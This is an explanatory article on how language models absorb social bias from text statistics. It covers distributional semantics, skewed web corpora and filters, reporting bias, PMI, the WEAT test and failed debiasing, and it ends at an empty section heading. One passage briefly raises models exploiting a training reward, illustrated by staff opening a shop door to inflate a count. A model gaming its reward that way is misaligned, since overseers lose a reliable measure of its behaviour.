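# Bias in language models that learn from text statistics without situated interaction

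## Learning language from text, and the claim that this causes bias

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, predicts how a text continues. It learns mostly from text that people wrote for other people, and along with grammar and facts it picks up the associations in that text, including stereotypes about gender, ethnicity, religion and age. Researchers have tried many ways to reduce these biases, but Beuls and Van Eecke (2024), in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?*, think the biases come from how the models learn language. The models learn from the distribution of words in text, without a conversation partner or a shared scene to talk about. Children learn by communicating with the people around them, and Beuls and Van Eecke want machines to learn more as children do.

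### Words and the company they keep

The idea behind learning language from text predates language models. In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) proposed to describe a language purely by which of its parts occur with which others. He defined an element's distribution as the sum of all its environments, where an environment is the other elements in an utterance, each in its position. Harris thought such a description complete "without intrusion of other features such as history or meaning". The British linguist J. R. Firth supplied the slogan: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" This work led to the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Distributional learning is learning about words only from which other words they occur with.

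Beuls and Van Eecke illustrate it with salmon and cod. Both words often appear near *swim* and *dinner*, but *chips* is more common near *cod*, and *river* is more common near *salmon*. Counting these co-occurrences over a large collection of text, or corpus, gives each word a row of numbers. The counts below are invented.

| | swim | dinner | river | chips | election |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| salmon | 40 | 50 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
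| cod | 35 | 55 | 5 | 40 | 0 |
| democracy | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 60 |

Each row can be treated as an arrow in five-dimensional space. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if the words share no contexts. The cosine is 0.81 for *salmon* and *cod* and 0.03 for *salmon* and *democracy*. The similarity between the two fish comes only from the contexts in which the words appear, without any information about fish.

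Harris wrote that language and meaning are closely related, but he did not take distribution as a picture of the world, because the structure of a language does not match the structure of physical nature or of anyone's experience one to one. Firth's slogan has lost some of its meaning through repetition. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep*, found that the two linguists had divergent theories of meaning. Harris's theory, which language models inherited, considers only linguistic forms, while Firth's also counts a broader context as part of a word's company.

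### From word counts to chatbots

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or text, chosen so that similar uses get similar numbers. The rows in the table are a crude example. Programs such as word2vec, from 2013, learned much shorter lists by adjusting the numbers until they helped to predict neighbouring words, and these lists outperformed raw counts on almost every task. Newer models compute a separate embedding for each occurrence of a word, so the *mouse* that ran and the *mouse* that broke have different embeddings. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) describes large language models as a generalisation of distributional semantics for this reason, and adds that distributional models absorb the prejudices in their data and often amplify them.

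A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text "So long and thanks for" is followed by *all* with probability 0.44 and *the* with probability 0.33. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Chatbots answer questions the same way, since an answer is a likely continuation of a question.

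Pre-training is the first and largest training stage. Developers run the model over as many as tens of trillions of tokens, most of them from the web, and have it predict each token from those before it. After a wrong prediction, the training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights to make the right token more probable next time. Predicting well requires knowledge, so a model that can complete "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" has learned that these are flowers. In the same way, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, a model trained on text that often includes "The professor said that he" may learn to associate professors with men. Authors in the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of the text, which biases a model towards their topics and views.

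After pre-training, a model can continue text but follows instructions poorly. When someone asked an early version of GPT to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another, similar request. In post-training, developers address this by training the model on instructions with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which people or other models have marked the better one, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable.

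### What counts as bias

In everyday speech bias is a fault. Learning theorists also use the word for any leaning that a system has before it takes in the case at hand. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, puts this wide sense into a formula:

bias = 1 / D( P(output | input) ‖ P(output) )

P(output | input) is the set of probabilities a system gives its possible outputs when it has an input, and P(output) is the set it would give without one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when the two are the same. A system that gives the same answers whatever the evidence therefore has infinite bias. Bias in this sense is not blameworthy in itself, because a learner with no prior leanings could not generalise from limited data.

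Social bias is a narrower kind of bias, a systematic difference in how a model describes or treats people because of the group they belong to. The examples in Jurafsky and Martin include demeaning stereotypes, transcription software that makes more errors with speakers of African American English, and language models that discriminate against people who write in that dialect. To isolate harmful bias, Resnik compares a system's output with the output it would give without any of the information it ought not to use, such as a person's ethnicity. The further apart the two outputs are, the worse the bias. (The printed formula takes the inverse of that distance, which would make a system that ignores ethnicity infinitely biased, so the description in words is the better guide.) Resnik leaves open the moral question of which information a system ought not to use.

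It also matters whether the association behind a social bias is true. A model that links professors only with male pronouns has learned an inaccurate association from text, because many professors are women. Other associations are accurate but unacceptable, meaning that they match real statistics but people should still not use them to judge an individual. Resnik observes that a nurse in the United States is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, which is statistically correct because most nurses are women. Yet most people would object to a party guest who met a man in a suit and a woman in a dress and assumed that she was the likelier nurse of the two.

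Any remedy that gives a model experience of the world will affect the two cases differently. Meeting real professors would weaken the link between professors and men, but meeting real nurses would, if anything, strengthen the link between nurses and women. The party guest has broken a norm about how to treat people and has no false belief about nurses to correct. Watching more nurses would not teach the guest that norm, although someone at the party who takes offence might. Resnik's conclusion that harmful bias is inevitable in large language models as now designed rests on a further argument about whether text can mark such differences at all.

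### What text leaves out

Grounding is a connection between words and something outside text, such as perception, action or a partner's intentions, which text alone seems to lack. Researchers use the term for different connections. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) sorts these uses into five, three of which bear on bias.

Referential grounding ties a representation to the thing it stands for. The word *Paris*, a map of Paris and someone's wish to go there all hook onto the same city. Sensorimotor grounding ties a concept to perceptions and movements, as when a person's concept of football is bound up with the feel of kicking and the look of a pitch. Communicative grounding takes place between speakers, who keep checking that they have understood each other and in this way build up common ground. If someone asks for the box in a room with two boxes, the other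 person asks which one. (The remaining uses are relational grounding, which connects words with other words, and epistemic grounding, which connects them with a store of knowledge. Distributional learning provides relational grounding in abundance.)

Philosophers have argued mostly about reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that reference alone determines whether a model's internal states are about anything in the world, and that a model trained only on text can have it. For an internal state to refer, it must carry information about something in the world, and the system must have kept it, through evolution, learning or training, because it carries that information. Text can meet the first condition because the people who wrote it perceive the world and act in it. Post-training for factual accuracy can meet the second because it keeps the states that help produce true answers. Cojocariu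 (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, accepts that reference is the relevant notion but denies that the problem is solved.

This dispute matters less for bias than one might expect. A person with a stereotype about nurses still uses the word *nurse* to refer to nurses; otherwise the stereotype would not be about nurses. Communicative grounding is more likely to matter. Two people may connect the same word to the world differently because they have different experiences and knowledge, and Coelho Mollo and Millière note that only joint effort in conversation aligns their uses. That process could reveal a one-sided association, but the association could also go unnoticed if both speakers hold it.

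Situated interaction is communication between agents who share a scene, have goals, and can see whether the other has understood. *What A Situated Language-Using Agent Must be Able to Do* (Schlangen, 2023) characterises the face-to-face case as a direct, purposeful encounter between free, independent but similar agents. They are free because neither can force the other to understand as intended, and independent because each has its own history and knowledge. They are similar enough to start from shared assumptions, but only discover how similar they are as they interact. When an assumption fails, they repair it with a question or a correction, and may learn something lasting from the repair.

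### The argument of Beuls and Van Eecke

Beuls and Van Eecke use "situational grounding" to mean referential, sensorimotor and communicative grounding together, all of which children get. Following the psychologist Michael Tomasello, they say children have two sets of skills, intention reading and pattern finding. A child who hears "bear gone" as a stuffed bear disappears from view can guess from the scene what the speaker means. On hearing "ball gone" as a ball disappears, the child can extract the pattern "X gone" and the separate words *bear* and *ball*. Such guesses are often wrong. One Flemish toddler had heard adults say *goed weekend* ("have a good weekend") when leaving day care, took it for an ordinary goodbye, and said it at home before going to fetch a toy from another room. Later conversations correct these errors, because expressions that help communication grow stronger with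 use, while those that hinder it change their function or fade.

In Beuls and Van Eecke's view, a language model has an enormous capacity for finding patterns but no access to the intentions behind the words. They trace several weaknesses of the models of the time to this lack of access, including invented facts, unreliable reasoning, the need for huge amounts of data and sensitivity to bias, which they discuss last and only briefly. Training makes a model reproduce the word patterns of its corpus. Because the human-written texts in the corpus at times "literally contain stereotypes, hate speech, or fringe opinions", a model can become biased even without over-generalising from true correlations. They consider cleaning the data laudable but say it does not scale, because the task is difficult and there is so much text. They see the absence of situated and intentional communication during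 learning as the underlying cause of these problems.

The point about cleaning is well founded. GPT-3, a 2020 model, learned from 300 billion tokens, which is more than anyone can read. By comparison, a child has encountered an estimated 60 million by the age of five. Automatic filters introduce their own biases. Jurafsky and Martin report that classifiers for toxic language often flag harmless text in African American English, and that models trained on the filtered data get worse at recognising toxicity.

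The further claim that interaction would cure the bias is less secure. If interaction helps because the learner needs less input, which someone can then inspect, a small and carefully chosen text corpus would offer the same benefit without interaction. If it helps through feedback, the result depends on what the feedback penalises. In the account of language learning above, an expression loses strength when it gets in the way of understanding. A stereotype that speaker and listener share need not do that, and may even help the listener guess who is meant. Each time it does, it gains strength.

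Beuls and Van Eecke write that artificial agents that learn by interacting will still mirror the biases of their learning environment, but that these will "likely be easier to mitigate" than biases from masses of text that nobody can curate. Press releases from their universities, VUB in Brussels and UNamur in Namur, go further and call the resulting models "less prone to hallucinations and biases". Biases that are easier to correct are not necessarily fewer. The article's experiments test whether communicating agents come to understand each other and their surroundings, and do not measure how many biases the agents have or how easily those can be corrected.

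### How much of "text only" holds in late 2026

Beuls and Van Eecke grant that a premise of the argument would no longer hold if models learned from something like human perception and action, with something like human communication as an added objective. In 2024, they judged existing extensions of the models to be far from that.

Training still begins with text prediction. In a draft from August 2026, Jurafsky and Martin describe pre-training as predicting one token after another in enormous text corpora. They find the same mechanism in agents, which are models that act by calling other programs such as search engines or calculators. Developers add the possible actions to the tokens the model can generate, and the model produces an action the same way it produces a word.

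"Text only" no longer describes the input of the leading models, which also train on images. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention models for robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that train on images and language together with the robot's bodily states and records of its movements. This training favours internal states that help the robot choose successful actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect less from adding a camera or a robot body to a language model that has already been trained, and they consider images and bodies neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

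The training objective has changed too, because a model that learns from human preferences or checked answers is no longer only imitating text. Beuls and Van Eecke acknowledged this in 2024, but they doubted that any reward could replace communication without encouraging models to exploit the reward. They compared the problem to a shop that rewards its staff for how often the front door opens. The count is a fair sign of how busy the shop is until the staff start opening the door themselves. A preference rating has a similar weakness because the rater may never have needed the answer, and an automatic check of a sum involves no listener.

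A model that acts as an agent is closer to being in a situation, because it pursues a goal and receives the results of its actions. The human partner contributes less. What a model learns from a user stays in the text of the conversation and does not change the weights, so the learning vanishes when the conversation ends, as Jurafsky and Martin put it. Current models also do little of the checking that communicative grounding consists of. They tend not to ask clarification questions and to proceed on wrong assumptions about what the user wants.

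## Where text misdescribes the world

A language model that reproduced its corpus perfectly would still be wrong about the world, because the corpus itself is skewed. Some people write far more than others, and filters delete some of the text. What remains includes hostile and outdated claims, and it omits much that writers thought too obvious to mention.

### Whose language is on the web

Most developers train on web pages that overlap with Common Crawl, a free archive that a non-profit organisation collects by visiting sites automatically. Besides favouring authors in rich countries, the web depends on a few prolific ones: according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a minority of active users produces most of its content. The archive's languages are uneven too. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026)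 gives these shares:

| Language | Common Crawl pages (%) | World's speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 |

English may make up a smaller share of the web than of the archive. W3Techs (2026) found English on 49.7% of the websites whose language it could identify. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, estimates that 20% of web pages are in English and 19% in Chinese. If the lower figure for English is closer to the truth, much of the English in training data is there because of which pages crawlers visit and developers keep.

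Developers seem to add to the imbalance. For *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026), researchers had widely used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, generate text at random, and took the languages of the output as an estimate of the training mix. The output leaned strongly towards English, even by the standard of Common Crawl. *Structural Silence* (2026) puts the ratio of English to Bengali training tokens at about 67 to 1, although the two languages have broadly similar numbers of native speakers. (The ratio is rough, because it sets the Bengali part of one corpus against the English part of another.)

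When a language has little text online, a few publishers can supply much of it. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a cleaned collection of Common Crawl pages, for news outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. Such outlets account for 0.19% of English pages from 2025, but 17.8% of all Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones. More than half of the government-linked pages in Uyghur and Belarusian come from outlets without editorial independence.

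The share of English state-media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings of independence to every year; with the 2022 ratings, the rise is from 33% to 82%. The latest jump occurred because independent publishers had blocked the crawlers, not because governments published more. Pages from independent publishers fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less.

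Some varieties of English also appear much more often than others in training text. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, counted how often the forms in 1,813 pairs of American and British variants, such as spellings in *-ize* and *-ise*, appear in six pre-training corpora. Where the spelling differed, the American form's share was 73% in Wikipedia and 87% in a corpus of books. American forms also had a 76% share in 21 public post-training datasets, so post-training does not restore the balance.

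African American English is rare in training corpora. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 corpora with a classifier and found it in at most 0.18% of documents. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, the figure was 0.0009%. The true figures are probably lower. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read a sample from C4, another cleaned version of Common Crawl, and found features of the dialect in only 23% of the texts with the highest classifier scores. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne.

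Where the readers found features of the dialect, they thought 51% of the texts were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were companies' posts that imitated the dialect to sell something. A model trained on C4 therefore learns the dialect partly from imitations of it. The readers also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed little on which ones, so this figure deserves less weight.

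### What filters remove

Developers filter web text because it produces better models, but whether they select good text or remove bad text, someone has to define quality. In the German-language experiments of *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), several passes over a small, high-quality selection worked better than one pass over a larger, less filtered collection. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) attributes the main benefit to removing bad text at scale, since small selections lack diversity.

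One common method of filtering web pages for quality fits a small model to reference text, such as Wikipedia, and keeps the pages that the model predicts well. Pages in a dialect that the reference text lacks score badly. As *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* points out, automatic language identification is also unreliable for small languages, so the pipeline loses text in those languages before it reaches the quality filter.

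Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on web pages in African American English and in the English associated with White Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the pages in African American English. Within the dialect, most filters favoured transcripts of natural conversation over song lyrics and tweets. That is sensible, but few such transcripts exist online.

Cruder filters delete any text that contains a word on a list. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested two word lists and two classifiers on Common Crawl sentences that mention someone's gender or origin. The list of sexual terms used to filter C4 flagged 61% of the sentences about women and 47% of those about men. It flagged 77% of the sentences about transgender people and 49% of those about cisgender people. It also flagged 99% of the sentences about Central Americans.

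These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they are not the probability that a filter would remove an ordinary sentence about a woman. The other filters did not show the whole pattern. A list of slurs flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than sentences about cisgender people, and both classifiers flagged under 10% of the sentences about Central Americans. This is mainly evidence against word lists that ignore context.

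Two students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged, including a description of how doctors examine a wart. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the share for the whole web may differ. The filters also all let through 2,948 sentences that a separate safety model classed as toxic or as harmful portrayals of people.

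Developers run automatic filters over billions of pages, so cleaning can scale, contrary to Beuls and Van Eecke's objection. But these filters assess one page or sentence at a time. They can delete an insult, but not a stereotype that consists of slightly too many sentences about male professors, because none of those sentences is objectionable on its own.

### Hostile and outdated text

Some bias in a corpus is easy to see. The *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a Dutch collection, favours curated and moderated sources because sites like Reddit, and even Common Crawl in general, may contain many discriminatory, offensive or outdated opinions. Small corpora are easier to inspect, but they can have the same problem. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares the corpus of a competition, in which researchers train models on about as much text as a child encounters, with a far larger collection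 of books and Wikipedia articles. Both contain toxic and hateful sentences and mention men more than women, and models trained on them also lean towards men.

Web text also accumulates over many years. Gordon and Van Durme warned in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) that a program could still read very often that George Bush was president, although Barack Obama had held the office since 2009. Descriptions of past social conditions remain in text the same way. Suppose that half the texts about a profession date from a time when women held 10% of its jobs, and half from a time when they held 50%. A count over all the texts gives 30%, which matches neither period.

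Records of the past are also selective. Cyc, a hand-built database of common knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its only entries for people from that time were for famous ones.

### What people leave unsaid

A corpus would mislead a learner even if every group wrote equally and every sentence were true, because of reporting bias, the gap between how often something happens and how often people mention it. The philosopher Paul Grice offered an explanation for this gap. He saw conversation as cooperation and described maxims that speakers follow and expect others to follow. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Under the others, they say only what they have evidence for (quality), keep to what matters (relevance) and are clear (manner).

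A speaker who follows the maxim of quantity leaves out what the listener already knows. People rarely say *the man with two legs*, but they do say *the man with one leg*, because that helps the listener pick him out.

Gordon and Van Durme measured the gap between how common things are and how often people write about them, using about a trillion words of web text. *Murdered* occurred 2.8 million times and *breathed* only 0.7 million times. Writers described people as late 15 times as often as on time, and phrases such as *my head* were 400 times as common as phrases such as *my spleen*. Writers also favour what interests their readers. The United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006, yet plane crashes appeared in the text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

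The invented figures below show what happens when a learner relies on such frequencies. They describe a town of 10,000 people, including 1,000 newcomers who steal at the same rate as everyone else. The local newspaper rarely mentions a thief's origin unless the thief is a newcomer.

| Event in one year | Times it happens | Mentions per event | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone takes a breath | 70 billion | 1 per billion | 70 |
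| Someone commits a murder | 2 | 140 | 280 |
| An established resident steals (mentions that give the thief's origin) | 900 | 0.02 | 18 |
| A newcomer steals (mentions that give the thief's origin) | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |

The learner concludes that people murder four times as often as they breathe. It also concludes that newcomers commit 50 of every 68 thefts, or 74%, when the true share is 10%. Yet every sentence in the paper is true. The error comes from the reporting rates, because the ratio in the text is the ratio in the world multiplied by the ratio of those rates:

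50 / 18 = (100 / 900) × (0.5 / 0.02)

Ten times as much text would multiply both counts by ten and leave the ratio unchanged. A learner could correct the ratio if it had the reporting rates, but the paper does not print them.

Text contains indirect evidence of what is normal. As Gordon and Van Durme note, *Both my legs hurt* presupposes that people have two legs, and *I dropped the glass, but it didn't break* implies that dropped glasses often break. A learner that picks up such clues can do better than one that only counts how often things are mentioned. But Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that the models of the time overestimated the likelihood of very rare events and so amplified the bias in their corpora. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, say that large collections of common-sense statements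 have overcome the problem for text, but they find a related one in image captions.

These solutions suit facts that everybody knows, such as the number of legs people have. They help less with the thefts, because the townspeople have read the same newspaper and their assumptions about newcomers may repeat its error.

Reporting bias also complicates the case for situated interaction. Grice's maxims describe conversation, and two people who share a scene have even more reason to leave out what both can see. A child knows that people breathe without hearing anyone say so. The missing facts about bodies and objects would therefore have to come from perception, with or without a conversation partner. But few people witness thefts, so a learner living in the invented town would hear about most of them from others, who have the same reasons as the newspaper to dwell on the unusual.

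### Age and gender, checked against the census

Researchers can seldom say how far a stereotype departs from the truth, because they often lack a good measure of the truth. Age is an exception. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compares online images and text with the US census, which shows no systematic age difference between working women and men. Across 594 occupations in 2023, the share of women had almost no correlation with workers' median age (r = −0.05).

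Guilbeault and colleagues searched Google for images of 3,495 social categories, such as *doctor* and *neighbour*, and had 6,392 people sort the faces by gender and into seven age groups. In ordinary searches, women appeared younger than men by about a third of an age group. In datasets that recorded celebrities' real ages when each photograph was taken, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men on the film database IMDb and 5.35 years younger in Google's images. The study covered nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube.

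To test text, they measured how close each category was to sentences about women or men, and to sentences about young or old people, in a model's embeddings. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, categories more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with older age (r = 0.87). For example, *secretary* was associated with young people and women, and *chairman of the board* with old people and men. Eight other models, including word2vec and GPT-4, showed the same pattern.

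The link between the two associations is well supported, but its size is harder to interpret. If the gender and age scales point in similar directions in the embedding space, many different lists of words will produce a high correlation. The 3,495 categories also include many non-occupations, so the correlation of 0.87 is not directly comparable with the near-zero census figure.

The comparison with the census is closer for images, but it is coarse because the available data gave ages by gender only for five broad industries. Guilbeault and colleagues therefore grouped 867 occupations into those industries. In sales, services and production, working women were older than working men in every year they examined, but Google's images showed the men as older. In management, the images exaggerated the age gap.

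This comparison cannot show whether the pictures of a particular occupation, such as surgeons, are wrong, because it lacks census ages for women and men in single occupations. It also compares how old faces look with how old workers actually are. The celebrity photographs avoid that second problem, but they may accurately show who becomes famous while misrepresenting everyone else.

Guilbeault and colleagues also tested whether such pictures affect beliefs. In their experiment, 459 people in the United States searched Google for pictures of occupations or, in the control group, of unrelated things such as apples and guitars. They then estimated the average age of people in various occupations. Those who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 1.75 years lower than the control group's, and those who had uploaded a picture of a man gave estimates 0.64 years higher.

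Participants chose the pictures themselves, so these differences may partly reflect what they already believed. A comparison with the control group partly accounts for this. When people in the control group thought of an occupation as female, they judged its members to be 2.15 years younger than when they thought of it as male. The gap was 0.84 years wider in the group that had seen pictures of occupations.

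In the last test, ChatGPT, running the 2024 model GPT-4o mini, wrote 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names that were similar in popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. Applicants with female names were on average 1.6 years younger and had 0.92 fewer years of experience. When the model then scored the résumés out of 100, older applicants did better, as would be expected if they had more experience. But each year of age added about 0.04 points more for men than for women, a difference of little more than one point over 30 years. Older men scored highest, while young women scored higher than young men.

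The source of the pattern remains uncertain, partly because companies keep their training methods secret. In Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, Guilbeault calls the filters that companies apply to biased output a "simplistic approach" that can miss biases like this one. The *Nature* paper suggests the bias may come from who writes the text, since most Reddit users and Wikipedia editors are men. If so, training on text from a more equal mix of men and women might reduce the bias, but the study did not test this. Women may also share the stereotype, since the effect of the pictures in the experiment remained after controls for participants' gender.

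## How word co-occurrence becomes association inside a model

Language models learn stereotypes from text in which certain words keep appearing together. Researchers can trace an association from this text into the model by measuring co-occurrence counts in the corpus, then distances between embeddings, and finally the probabilities the model gives to whole sentences.

### Pointwise mutual information

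A raw count of how often two words co-occur is hard to interpret on its own, because common words occur near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) allows for this. It is the logarithm of how much more often two words co-occur than they would if they were independent:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ]

A window is a stretch of text of fixed length, such as ten words. P(u) and P(v) are the shares of windows that contain each word, and P(u, v) is the share that contains both. With a base-2 logarithm, PMI is measured in bits, and each additional bit means the pair is twice as common relative to chance. A PMI of zero means the words occur together exactly as often as expected by chance.

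In an invented example of a million text windows, *nurse* occurs in 1,000, *she* in 50,000 and *he* in 100,000. Since *she* is in 5% of all windows, we would expect it by chance in 5% of the windows with *nurse*, which is 50.

| Pair | Windows expected by chance | Windows observed | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse, she | 50 | 200 | 4 | +2 bits |
| nurse, he | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | −1 bit |

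The two values differ by 3 bits, or a factor of eight. The observed counts differ only by a factor of four, but *he* is twice as common as *she* in this text, and PMI corrects for that.

It does not remove reporting bias, so *newcomer* and *thief* could still have a high PMI in the invented town's newspaper.

### Links between words that never meet

A full table of PMI values has one row and one column for every word, and most of its cells are empty. Embeddings compress each row into a few hundred numbers. This saves space and also creates associations between words that never occur together in the text.

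A tiny table shows how. The PMI values are again invented, and a zero stands for no link.

| | patient | care | she |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| caregiver | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In this corpus *caregiver* never occurs near *she*. Now give each row and each column a single number, so that multiplying the two comes as close as possible to the value in each cell. The best choice, by least squares, is 0.79 for *nurse*, 0.62 for *caregiver*, 2.81 for *patient* and for *care*, and 1.58 for *she*. Multiplying them produces a new table:

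| | patient | care | she |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| caregiver | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

*Caregiver* now has a link of 1.0 with *she*, which comes entirely from the words *patient* and *care* that it shares with *nurse*. Real embeddings keep far more than one number per word, so any single cell is usually less distorted, but they also combine evidence from many thousands of contexts.

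Filling gaps this way also makes embeddings useful. A program that has processed little text about caregivers can still place *caregiver* near words for other people who look after the sick. But the arithmetic treats *she* like any other context and has no way to mark it as one that should not carry over to related words.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, report that compression substantially amplifies the signal in raw co-occurrence probabilities, and that their pilot experiments with the uncompressed probabilities gave much weaker results. Models that learn from other kinds of data can also amplify bias. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites image-labelling models with more gender bias than the datasets they learned from.

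### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan based their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) on psychology's Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. People are quicker when flowers share a response key with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how closely people link the concepts. WEAT replaces speed with the cosine similarity between word embeddings.

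The test uses two sets of target words, X and Y (such as flowers and insects), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (such as pleasant and unpleasant words). The association of a single word w is the difference between its average closeness to each attribute set:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size then compares the two target sets:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

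If flowers and insects lean equally towards pleasant words, d is zero. It reaches its maximum of 2 only when all the words in X share one value of s and all the words in Y share another. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the researchers also calculate how often randomly dividing the target words into two sets would produce a difference at least as large.

They applied the test to GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings with 300 numbers per word, trained on 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl text. All ten comparisons came out in the same direction as in people. Five are below.

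| Target words | Attribute words | d in people | d in embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

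The values in the last two columns are not comparable because the human studies measure spread between people and the embedding tests measure spread between words, with only eight words in some sets. A d of 1.81 means that the male and female names hardly overlapped in their associations, not that the embeddings have two and a half times as much gender bias as the people.

The same embeddings also contained accurate information. Across 50 occupations, how close an occupation's name was to female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States in 2015. For first names that both men and women use, the correlation with census figures was 0.84. The link between *nurse* and women is therefore one of the accurate but unacceptable associations, while the pleasantness of a name doesn't correspond to any fact about the world.

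A correlation of 0.90 means that the occupations are in roughly the right order, but an embedding that exaggerated every gap between men and women could reach the same figure. An embedding can also be accurate about one property and wrong about another. Guilbeault and colleagues found an age gap between men and women in embeddings that does not appear in the census.

Caliskan and colleagues also argue that before proposing a more complicated explanation of a person's prejudice, one should check whether the person could have absorbed it simply by learning the language. This bears on Beuls and Van Eecke's proposal, because a child who learns through conversation still hears words in skewed combinations. The idea that people absorb prejudice this way remains a hypothesis, as the study tested embeddings, not children. In an earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora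 necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) add that prejudice differs from other learned regularities only in its harmful consequences, so no algorithm can remove it without knowledge of the society concerned.

### Why removing a gender direction fails

Subtracting the vector for *she* from the vector for *he* gives a direction from female to male. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues defined a word's gender bias as its position along this direction. They then set that position to zero for every word except those gendered by definition, such as *mother* and *queen*. Afterwards *nurse* was no closer to *she* than to *he*. In 2018 Zhao and colleagues trained new embeddings that put most of the gender information into one number per word, which users could remove.

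Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender bias remained in the repaired embeddings. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original embeddings and had an algorithm sort the repaired versions into two groups, without giving it any gender information. After Bolukbasi's repair, the groups matched the words' original leanings in 92.5% of cases, compared with 99.9% before it. After Zhao's, they matched in 85.6% of cases. Chance would give about 50%.

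In a second test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 words labelled with their original gender leaning, then had it predict the leaning of 4,000 others from their debiased embeddings. Its accuracy was 88.9% for Bolukbasi's method and 96.5% for Zhao's. In tests modelled on the WEAT, the debiased embeddings still associated female names with family and the arts.

The small table above shows why. Deleting the column for *she* leaves *nurse* and *caregiver* with identical rows, so anyone who knows that *nurse* was associated with women can guess the same of *caregiver*. Likewise, removing one direction from the embeddings hardly changes how close ordinary words are to each other. In the repaired embeddings, *nurse* was still near *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*.

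Part of what the algorithm recovered was probably subject matter. The most female-leaning words included *breastfeeding* and *bra*, and the most male-leaning ones *training camp* and *knee surgery*, so separating sport from everything else would already classify many words correctly. A program that screens job applications, the use that worried Gonen and Goldberg, can still favour men through sporting vocabulary without using a gendered word. But because gender and subject matter overlap, erasing every trace of gender would also erase much of what the embeddings record about sport and childcare.

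### When bias appears during training

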